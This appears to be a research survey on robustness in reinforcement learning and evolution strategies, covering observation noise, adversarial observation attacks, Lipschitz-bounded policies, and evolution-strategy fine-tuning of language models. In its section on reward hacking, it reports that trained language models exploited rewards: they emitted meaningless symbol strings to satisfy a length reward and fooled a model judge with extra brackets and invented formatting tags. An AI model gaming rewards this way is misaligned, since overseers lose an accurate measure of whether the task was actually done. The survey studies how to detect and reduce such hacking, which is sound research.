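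More recent work supports the value of variation, but not a fixed ranking of algorithms. *NEAT and HyperNEAT based Design for Soft Actuator Controllers* (2025) tested evolved controllers on nine soft actuators. NEAT produced the most robust controllers, but its best result on the double-pole task was the lowest of the five algorithms. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), the agent's neural wiring changed with its simulated age. Controllers optimised at several ages generally still followed moving patterns and approached a light at ages they had not trained for, while those optimised only for the final age did not.

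### What this implies for noisy observations

Milano and Nolfi, Pagliuca and Nolfi, and Carvalho and Nolfi all left observation noise out of their experiments. Carvalho and Nolfi's abstract mentions variation in sensor readings, but they disturbed only the starting posture and the motor commands in their experiments. Varied starts widen the range of observations a policy receives, but every reading is still accurate.

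Action noise can even push the search in the wrong direction. Suppose a robot tries to keep a single number x at zero. At each step it reads x with sensor noise of standard deviation τ and corrects by k times the reading, while action noise of standard deviation a disturbs the result:

x_next = x − k(x + τη) + aξ

Here η and ξ are independent standard Gaussian draws. For k between 0 and 2, the variance of x settles at

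(k²τ² + a²) / (k(2 − k))

With accurate sensors (τ = 0), this is lowest at k = 1, where the robot corrects the whole error at every step. With a = 0.3 and τ = 1, it is lowest at about k = 0.26.

| Correction k | Variance with accurate sensors | Variance with sensor noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

A search with action noise and accurate sensors would select k = 1, which triples the variance once the sensors become noisy. The Breakout policies differ in a similar way, since an agent that stays in one place hardly needs to see the ball, while one that intercepts it depends on what it sees.

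Training with action noise can still help with small sensor errors, because these cause errors in the robot's actions. At k = 1, sensor noise of 0.3 disturbs x exactly as much as action noise of 0.3. Training with varied bodies may help more, as it seemed to for PPO in Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, but evolved policies still need to be tested this way.

The closest evidence for evolved policies concerns a lasting change in the readings of a robot's light sensors. *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) evolved robot controllers in bright light and then dimmed it sharply. The controllers worked well under the original conditions but often struggled after such changes. The paper proposes Hebbian adaptation, in which the robot keeps adjusting the connections between its neurons according to the neurons' activity. Varying the light during evolution would test more directly whether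 the search can find a controller that needs no such adjustment.

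## Observation errors chosen by an attacker, and direct limits on sensitivity

All the observation errors discussed so far were random or fixed in advance. An attacker who can alter the sensor readings can instead choose the errors that do the most harm. To measure this worst case, researchers usually cap the size of the errors and look for the largest drop in return that errors within the cap can cause. A policy that does well on average under random errors can still do badly in this worst case.

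### Random and chosen errors of the same size

An observation error e changes a linear score θ·s, computed from n observed numbers, by θ·e. If e has length r and a random direction, its squared length is spread evenly, on average, over n perpendicular directions, only one of which lies along θ. The typical change in the score is therefore r‖θ‖/√n. An attacker can choose an error of the same length that points directly opposite θ, which lowers the score by r‖θ‖, √n times the typical change from a random error.

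| Observation | Numbers observed, n | Effect of a chosen error relative to a random one |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 times |
| An image of 100 by 100 pixels | 10,000 | 100 times |
| Four Atari frames of 84 by 84 pixels | 28,224 | 168 times |

Suppose θ has length 1, n is 10,000 and the true score is 0.5. Random errors of about 0.1 per pixel flip the sign of the score about 3 times in 10 million, while errors of just over 0.005 per pixel can flip it every time if an attacker chooses them. Passing a test with random noise is therefore very weak evidence that an agent that sees images can resist attack.

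Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this √n relation holds for linear classifiers, and for nonlinear ones if the boundary between two decisions curves little enough. They also considered an attacker who can change the input only within m randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs errors √(n/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is 10 times as long, while random noise needs to be about 100 times as long.

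Memory helps less against an attacker, too, because an attacker can push all the readings that the agent averages in the same direction.

### Attacks on trained policies

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested policies trained by DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games. Small changes to the images, chosen by an attacker, made all the policies perform worse, though TRPO and A3C seemed more resistant than the value-based DQN. Such and colleagues later saw a similar pattern with random noise. In the 2017 paper, changes computed for one policy also worked against policies trained by other algorithms, so keeping a policy's weights secret is weak protection.

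One defence is to attack the agent during training. This takes extra computation, because the errors must be recalculated as the policy changes, and it may replace one weakness with another. On Atari, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) looked for the smallest errors that changed a policy's decision. In policies trained against attacks, these errors were more concentrated at low frequencies (smooth changes across the image), which suggests that the training made the policies more sensitive to such changes.

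### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Another approach is to build a network that cannot react strongly to any small error. A function f has a Lipschitz bound γ if, for every pair of inputs,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖

With γ = 4, an observation error of length 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.04. The bound limits the Jacobian D_s everywhere, including at observations that never occurred in training. The earlier linear policy with weights (3, 40) has a Lipschitz constant of 40.1, so a bound of 5 would rule it out, even though the stray weight of 40 never affected a return in training.

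The simplest way to enforce a bound on sensitivity is spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. Common activation functions such as tanh do not stretch differences, so the whole network cannot stretch them either. But the network can end up much less sensitive than the bound allows. Suppose the first layer keeps one number and shrinks another to a tenth, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 1, but together they shrink both numbers to a tenth. Cayley layers avoid this problem by preserving lengths exactly. Sandwich layers limit the network as a whole, so a single layer can stretch its input more if other layers compensate.

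Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained such networks with PPO. One task was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, for which the best policy switches sharply between pushing one way and the other. A Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of γ = 4 smoothed these switches and scored −157, compared with −153 for an ordinary network. The bounded network could keep the pendulum upright when observations arrived 0.1 seconds late or contained small errors chosen by an attacker, but the ordinary network could not. A bound of 3 was too tight and harmed performance.

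They also trained networks on the Atari game Pong, where the best possible score is 21. For each type of network, they averaged over four training runs and 20 games and recorded the smallest errors that made the policy lose. The last two columns below show the sizes of these errors as multiples of the ordinary network's.

| Network | Bound γ | Score without errors | Random noise needed to beat it | Chosen errors needed to beat it |
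|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 20.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | −18.7 | never won | never won |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cayley | 100 | 20.4 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | 1.9 | over 10 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 1.8 | 9.4 |

The Cayley network would have ranked slightly below the ordinary one in a test with random noise, although it withstood errors chosen by an attacker that were nearly three times as large as those the ordinary one withstood. The Sandwich network with γ = 10 lost 0.6 points of clean score but had the best protection in the test, slightly ahead of the one with γ = 5. Tighter bounds also slowed learning, and the networks with γ = 5 may not have finished training.

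These results are for particular attacks, and a stronger attack might succeed with smaller errors. The Lipschitz bound guarantees a limit on how much an observation error can change the network's output, but it does not directly limit the loss of return.

### Keeping a gap between actions

At γ = 20, the Sandwich network's largest measured sensitivity was about 1/60 of the ordinary network's, but it withstood attacker-chosen errors only about 5 times as large. This is probably because its scores for the different actions were also closer together. Halving every score halves the Lipschitz constant without changing which action scores highest, just as scaling the weights leaves the linear cart-pole policy unchanged. Robustness to these errors depends on the gap between the best and second-best scores relative to the Lipschitz constant.

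Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, derived a guarantee from the gap between the two highest action scores. In their network, changing each observed number by at most ε changes each action's score by at most ε. The best action's score can fall by ε while another's rises by ε, so the decision cannot change as long as the gap exceeds 2ε. A gap of 0.1, for example, protects against every error of less than 0.05 per observed number.

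Their network was hard to train directly by trial and error, so they first trained an ordinary policy, recorded 50,000 to 100,000 of its observations and actions, and trained the bounded network to copy those actions while keeping a wide gap. On the Atari game RoadRunner, attacker-chosen errors of up to 5/255 of the pixel range reduced the original DQN policy's score from 43,390 to 0, while the copy's score fell only from 43,697 to 40,905. Across four Atari games, the copies lost less than 1.7% of their score on average at this error size. The guarantee covered more than 99.6% of their actions, but only for errors of up to 1/255.

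When observations were accurate, the copied policies performed slightly worse than the originals on MountainCar and a lunar landing task. Nie and colleagues made the copies using only the original policies' observations and actions, so their method could equally copy an evolved policy.

Even small changes in the actions can add up if the system is nearly unstable, as with Doyle's controller. Related work therefore limits how the whole loop of controller and environment responds. *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (2023) used controllers designed this way on a simulated magnetic suspension and a rotary-arm pendulum, and could tune the trade-off between performance and robustness. *React to Surprises* (2025) shows that these properties can fail when unknown disturbances act on a partially observed nonlinear system.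 Its own design guarantees a bounded response to such disturbances.

### Training for predictable behaviour

An agent can also become less sensitive to its sensors by behaving more regularly. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards behaviour with high total correlation, which is the amount of information saved by describing an episode as a whole instead of each step separately. Suppose an agent alternates between left and right, starting on a random side. Each of ten actions is equally likely to be left or right, so describing them separately takes ten bits. The first action determines the rest, so describing the whole sequence takes only one bit, and its total correlation is nine bits.

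Total correlation is too hard to compute for a real agent, so they maximise a lower bound. The agent compresses its observation s into an internal summary z, using an encoder f. Two extra networks, both written q here, predict the next summary z′ and the action a from recent history. The reward becomes

r* = r + α · [log(q(z′ | past) / f(z′ | s′)) + log(q(a | past) / π(a | s))]

On average, each logarithm is at most zero, and it equals zero when the prediction matches what the agent does. The extra term therefore penalises reactions that were not predicted from the history, but the agent can still react if doing so earns enough reward. An agent that always pushes right would incur no penalty, so the task's reward has to rule out such behaviour.

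You and colleagues added this to SAC and trained it on eight simulated robot tasks with accurate observations, using 20 seeds per task. It averaged 832 over the eight tasks, compared with 757 for plain SAC. When they then added fresh Gaussian noise to the observations, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.1, their method had the best combined score of those compared. They divided each score by the best method's return on the task, so part of this lead probably comes from better performance without noise.

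In a closer comparison with plain SAC, the method handled noisy observations better on Walker Stand but about equally well on Cheetah Run. It is unclear how much the predictable actions contributed. The published settings gave the action term a weight of only one millionth, so nearly all the pressure was on the internal summary.

These tests did not include errors chosen by an attacker. The penalty is an average over training observations, so it does not limit how strongly the agent reacts to unfamiliar ones. It would also fail to detect the stray weight of 40, which a Lipschitz bound would detect.

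You et al. also measured regularity by compressing a recording of each episode with a standard file-compression program. A population-based search could try a simpler version that subtracts the compressed size directly from the return, since an evolution strategy needs no gradient of its score.

### What the methods cost

| Method | Extra work in training | Cost with accurate sensors | What it protects against |
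|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the observations | More episodes, because scores become less reliable | None in Li's cart-pole experiment, near-total failure for PPO in another | Errors like those in training |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Choosing γ, and slower learning when γ is small | 0.6 points out of 20.1 on Pong at γ = 10, but severe with a loose bound | Large changes in output from any small error, random or chosen |
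| Predictable behaviour | Two extra networks and settings that vary by task | None on average over eight tasks | Random noise, on some tasks |

The three methods were tested on different tasks and with different algorithms, so the results do not show which has the smallest drawbacks. Only the bounded network has a guarantee against errors chosen by an attacker, but it needs a task that smooth behaviour can solve. One could also train a bounded network on noisy observations and use the scores to see how much sensitivity the task can tolerate.

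### Removing weights and attacking observations

In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, ul Abdeen and Jin (2025) tested changes to a policy's weights together with attacks on its observations. They trained PPO policies for Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah, then set some weights to zero according to size, removing the smallest, the largest or a narrow band in between. They measured how much higher or lower each altered policy's return was than the original's, first with accurate observations and then under attack.

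Removing small weights badly reduced the return, both with accurate observations and under attack. Removing the largest weights sometimes raised it on Hopper and Walker2D, and the gain was only slightly smaller under attack. This fits the earlier inequality, in which large first-layer weights allow high sensitivity to the input. But the policies also improved with accurate observations, so the gain may instead reflect that they had not finished learning.

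Gains under attack are also easy to achieve when the original policy already fails. In ul Abdeen and Jin's tests, Hopper's return was near zero once the error size reached 0.5, and their main comparison used a size of 2. A damaged policy that hardly uses its observations could score higher than that. Their attacks may not have been close to the worst case, because the simplest one did more damage than two methods that refine the errors over several steps.

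The study shows that removing certain weights can help a policy both with and without an attack. It does not show that flat policies resist attacks, because setting some weights to zero is very different from adding small random noise to all of them. A test could measure how well many policies with equal returns tolerate random weight noise, and check whether this predicts how well they tolerate observation errors chosen by an attacker.

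### Attacks on evolved policies

No published study seems to have attacked the observations of policies trained by an evolution strategy or a genetic algorithm, although a limited search could have missed one. The closest evidence concerns image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) found that evolved classifiers were vulnerable to attack, much like hand-designed ones. Some image preprocessing also enlarged the errors before they reached the network. Evolved policies could have the same problem when they rescale their observations, so a fair comparison has to report any rescaling.

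There is little reason to expect evolved policies to be safe from these attacks. An attacker needs to know how the finished network responds to its input, regardless of whether training used gradients. Random movement in an evolution strategy's update could even make attacks easier. In the earlier example of 1,000 idle weights that had drifted, random noise of 0.1 on every input flipped the decision about 3% of the time. An attacker could flip it every time by changing each input by less than 0.01. Without the drift, the attacker would have to change the one useful input by 1.

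Either weight decay or a bounded network would limit this drift. Bounded networks also suit population-based search, because layers such as Sandwich satisfy the bound for any parameter values, so the search could perturb the parameters freely and every copy would stay within the bound. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, did something similar with random search. They started from a linear controller that kept the system stable and added a network that could not destroy that stability, so every controller they tried during learning was stable. Their guarantee concerns stability in linear systems, and they did not set out to test attacks on evolved policies.

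For small problems, one can calculate the worst case instead of searching for attacks. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how far the sensor's error probabilities can move before a finished policy's return could fall below a chosen minimum. Allowing a larger deviation can never improve the worst case, so they can find the limit by repeatedly halving an interval. They treat fixed error probabilities separately from those that depend on what has happened so far, as when an attacker waits until a robot is on a ledge. The method works regardless of how the policy was trained, but it requires a finite model of the task and a policy with finite memory. It has handled tens of thousands of states, far fewer than the number of possible Atari images.

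## Evolution strategies on language models

When a language model acts as a policy, its observation is the text it receives and its action is the text it writes. The largest language models trained with an evolution strategy have billions of weights. Earlier work stopped at a few million weights and often used 10,000 or more copies per step. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used only 30 copies per step to fine-tune (train further on a narrower task) existing models with up to 8 billion weights.

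### Thirty copies for billions of weights

Their method is close to the basic evolution strategy. Each copy answers the training questions, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, so differences in score come only from the weights. The program standardises the 30 scores and uses them to weight the perturbations. To save memory, it perturbs the model one layer at a time and stores random seeds instead of the noise, then regenerates the noise from the seeds when it needs to subtract it. Qiu and colleagues left out several features that Salimans and colleagues used, including ranks, mirrored pairs and weight decay.

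Extra copies only shorten the random sideways part of each step, so they stop helping once that movement does little harm. Dailey and colleagues saw this at about 30 copies when they measured the gain from single updates to a model with 7 billion weights. Larger models may need even fewer copies. In school mathematics tests from *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training reward from 0.529 to 0.494 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but only from 0.903 to 0.900 for one with 3 billion.

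The main test in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The evolution strategy beat both PPO and GRPO on all seven models. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a policy gradient method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. On Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights, the evolution strategy raised accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the other two methods reached at most 32.5%.

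*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did not reproduce the evolution strategy's lead over GRPO. It compared the same strategy with GRPO on two models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, GRPO reached 56.4%, compared with at most 14.8% in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. The earlier lead may therefore depend a lot on how well each group set up GRPO.

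### Steadier runs and reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also claim that the evolution strategy gives more consistent results and is less prone to reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. Both claims are based on a task in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a short wrong answer could score as well as a right one.

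Over four runs, the evolution strategy's final reward had a standard deviation of 0.004 or 0.008, depending on its settings, compared with between 0.038 and 0.062 for GRPO. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless a strong enough penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. This never happened with the evolution strategy, which had no such penalty.

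The proposed explanation is again that evolution strategies favour broad peaks, whereas a model that exploits the reward usually scores well only until its parameters are changed slightly. Qiu and colleagues also point out that GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it many chances to find an exploit.

This argument covers only exploits that need precise weights. Suppose one of the 30 copies finds a trick with a huge reward and the others all earn the same reward. Its standardised score is √29, or about 5.4, and the others get about −0.2. With α = σ/2, the centre moves about 9% of the way towards that copy in one update. Using ranks instead of raw rewards would have limited that copy's score to about 1.7. Later copies will probably miss the trick if it works only very near those weights. If it works over a wide region, many copies will find it and the search will keep moving that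 way. Using a population does not rule out exploits. The evolution strategies that Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran on Atari found a scoring bug in Qbert.

There is better evidence linking sharp peaks to reward hacking, but it comes from gradient-based training, not a population method. In work from February 2026, Ackermann and colleagues start from the fact that training usually relies on an imperfect substitute for the true reward, such as another model's judgement. If the true reward changes smoothly, two nearly identical answers should earn similar rewards. When the substitute gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, so a sharp peak in the substitute is a warning sign. They therefore maximise

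J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the average substitute reward and γ sets how strongly the penalty discourages steep slopes.

One experiment trained Qwen models on school mathematics, with a small language model as the judge. The table gives the true accuracy on test questions.

| Training | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
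| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Penalty on the gradient | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the gradient grew as they began to do so. In a separate summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness directly by perturbing the weights 32 times. They found that sharpness, gradient size and the substitute's errors fell together.

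So flatness can help against reward hacking, at least when the exploit sits on a sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could also favour a flat but wrong peak, though they did not observe this. An evolution strategy has the same risk, because it would favour an exploit that still works when the weights change.

### When every copy is worse than the parent

Dailey and colleagues found that by the end of training, an evolution strategy's copies scored worse than their parent. The scores should have been about equal if the strategy had settled where weight changes do no harm. They trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 4-by-4 Sudoku and on Countdown for 500 iterations each, with σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and 30 copies. Every copy was tested on the same 800 problems, which made the scores unusually precise.

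Early in training, a sizeable share of the copies beat the parent. That share later fell to zero, but the parent kept improving. The same happened with OLMo 2, another model with 7 billion weights.

To see how the region around the model changed during training, the researchers made 300 perturbed copies at each of several perturbation sizes. Around the original model, larger perturbations spread the scores out but left their average almost unchanged. By iteration 100, larger perturbations clearly lowered the scores, and by iteration 500 they lowered them even more. On Sudoku at iteration 500, copies perturbed with the σ used in training scored several standard deviations below the model they were copied from.

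The scores of bad copies were still informative, because a direction that did relatively well at a large perturbation size tended to do relatively well at a small one too. When Dailey and colleagues moved the model a short distance towards only the best of the 30 copies, it improved, but less than it did with the usual weighted sum. Smaller values of σ produced some copies that beat the parent but made training slower, because fine-grained roughness in the scores hid the differences between directions.

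These results suggest that the search does not always end on a plateau. The model started in a flat region and moved to one where random changes of the size used in training reliably hurt its performance. But the starting region was flat partly because the model already performed poorly there, so random changes could not make it much worse. An evolution strategy trades flatness against performance, so it can move to a more curved region if peak performance there is high enough.

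Readers also can't tell from "several standard deviations" how much accuracy the copies lost. If the parent solves 84% of problems and the copies average 80% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the copies are four standard deviations worse but have a robustness ratio of 0.95. The experiment also doesn't compare the result with a GRPO model of equal accuracy, which might be more or less fragile.

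Under the same settings, a model can survive large random changes and still be sensitive to new ones. If the random movements of about 0.00009 per weight per update add up as a random walk, they reach about 0.002 after 500 updates, twice the size of the perturbation that hurts the finished model. The parent probably survives because the search keeps correcting whatever harms the score, so the remaining movement is mostly in directions that don't matter for the task, whereas a new perturbation hasn't been corrected in this way.

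Researchers can also optimise explicitly for flatness, as in *ESSAM* (2026), which combines an evolution strategy with sharpness-aware minimisation to improve mathematical reasoning.

### Changing an agent's weights after training

Weight changes are a practical problem because companies often compress language models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning removes some weights or internal channels. Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a few values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.1 and each weight is stored in six bits, the allowed values are about 0.003 apart and the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.0009, close to the σ of 0.001 in the Sudoku experiment. With four bits, the error is more than four times as large.

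Wang and colleagues studied such changes in September 2026, again with reinforcement learning rather than a population method. Besides the internal noise described earlier, they tested pruning and quantisation on their shopping agent, which has 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the agent's success rate, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Unchanged | 20% of channels removed | 40% of individual weights removed | Six-bit weights |
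|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.0% | 2.3% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| Equal noise on every channel | 50.6% | 0.3% | 34.3% | 39.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 52.3% | 0.6% | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Less noise on sensitive channels | 60.0% | 12.4% | 50.2% | 55.7% |

The paper's own method, in the last row, estimates how strongly each internal channel affects learning, gives sensitive channels less noise, and adjusts the overall noise to the size of the gradient. It did best throughout, but no method worked well with four-bit weights, which reduced success on the shopping task to single digits.

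Equal noise lowered the success rate in every column, although the differences from ordinary training were often no larger than the variation between runs. An evolution strategy also applies noise of equal size everywhere, so this result is a reason not to assume that its models will survive compression. The evidence is indirect because Wang and colleagues multiplied internal signals by noise during gradient-based training, while an evolution strategy adds noise to the weights and needs no gradient.

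How much rounding hurts also depends on the task. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, the ordinary agent succeeded 87.6% of the time with its original weights and 87.0% with six-bit ones.

### Does tuning erase older abilities?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can damage abilities that the new reward doesn't measure. Researchers call this forgetting and disagree about whether evolution strategies cause more of it than reinforcement learning does.

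The case against evolution strategies began with Abdi and colleagues, who trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday situations continue. The evolution strategy nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 iterations. With further training, that score hardly improved, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 iterations, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Abdi and colleagues blame this larger change for the forgetting.

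Results were more mixed in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on four tasks in turn. With 300 iterations per task, the evolution strategy reached its highest accuracy on single tasks, but the model lost much of what it had learned on earlier ones. With 100 iterations, the evolution strategy was about as stable as GRPO. By the end of training, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. Its score for following written instructions had risen from 79.7% to 81.9% with the evolution strategy and fallen to 78.4% with GRPO.

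Most of the weight movement in these runs was random. A random walk with α = 0.00075, 30 copies and 4 billion weights should cover a distance of about 87 in 100 iterations, and the measured distance was 87.3. After four tasks the distance should have doubled, and it was 173. GRPO moved the weights only 1.8 over the same four tasks.

Hoy and colleagues also measured how much training on one task changed the model's answers on the other three. As a fraction of the change on the trained task, this side effect was 0.53 for the evolution strategy and 0.23 for GRPO. Its standard deviation across training runs was 0.41 for the evolution strategy and 0.11 for GRPO, so the consistency across runs that Qiu and colleagues found in the evolution strategy's reward did not extend to its side effects.

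Ba and colleagues defend the evolution strategy. In their experiments it moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet undoing most of the smaller changes barely affected performance on the trained task. They suspect the forgetting in the first study came from overfitting to its 200 training examples. They trained three models on a larger set of school mathematics questions and tested them on five other tasks. The next table, calculated from their results, gives the average change in percentage points from the original model. In the last two columns, a question counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right.

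| Model | Evolution strategy, one attempt | GRPO, one attempt | Evolution strategy, 32 attempts | GRPO, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Neither method caused serious forgetting here. GRPO looks better on a single attempt, which is what most users get, but worse than the evolution strategy when the model gets many attempts, because GRPO tends to concentrate on fewer kinds of answer. Ba and colleagues caution that the evolution strategy may preserve abilities unevenly across tasks and repeated updates.

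The competing explanations are hard to separate because longer training increases both random movement and repetition of the same examples. *Hyper-ES* (2026) favours the random-movement explanation, arguing that irrelevant updates accumulate and make direct evolution strategies unstable on large models. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) proposes a version meant to preserve earlier abilities while the model adapts without labelled answers.

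Settings may matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, causes far less forgetting than earlier papers reported if researchers choose settings partly to preserve old abilities. The difference between 100 and 300 iterations suggests that the same is true of evolution strategies. There is currently no good reason to say that evolution strategies generally cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and there is some reason to expect more forgetting when training continues after performance on the new task has stopped improving.

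### Altered prompts and faulty tools

For a language model, the counterpart of a noisy sensor is misleading or damaged text, such as a misspelled question or the wrong page from a search tool. A new prompt format that affects every question is like a fixed sensor offset, while a tool that fails on occasional calls is more like noise that changes at every step.

None of the papers cited here tests how models tuned by an evolution strategy handle altered prompts or faulty tool output. The tests of forgetting are clean, but they measure something else. The shopping agents read web pages, but Wang and colleagues disturbed the network, not the pages.

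Tolerance of small weight changes is a poor guide to how a model will handle such text. Changing one word can change the meaning of a whole question, so the calculations for small observation errors may not apply. Coping with a faulty tool can also require different behaviour, such as checking a result or calling the tool again. If a tool fails on 5% of calls, a task with 15 calls has a 54% chance of at least one failure. But when the tools used in training are accurate, a copy that checks every result scores no better than one that accepts them all, and it may score worse if the checks use up its limited steps.
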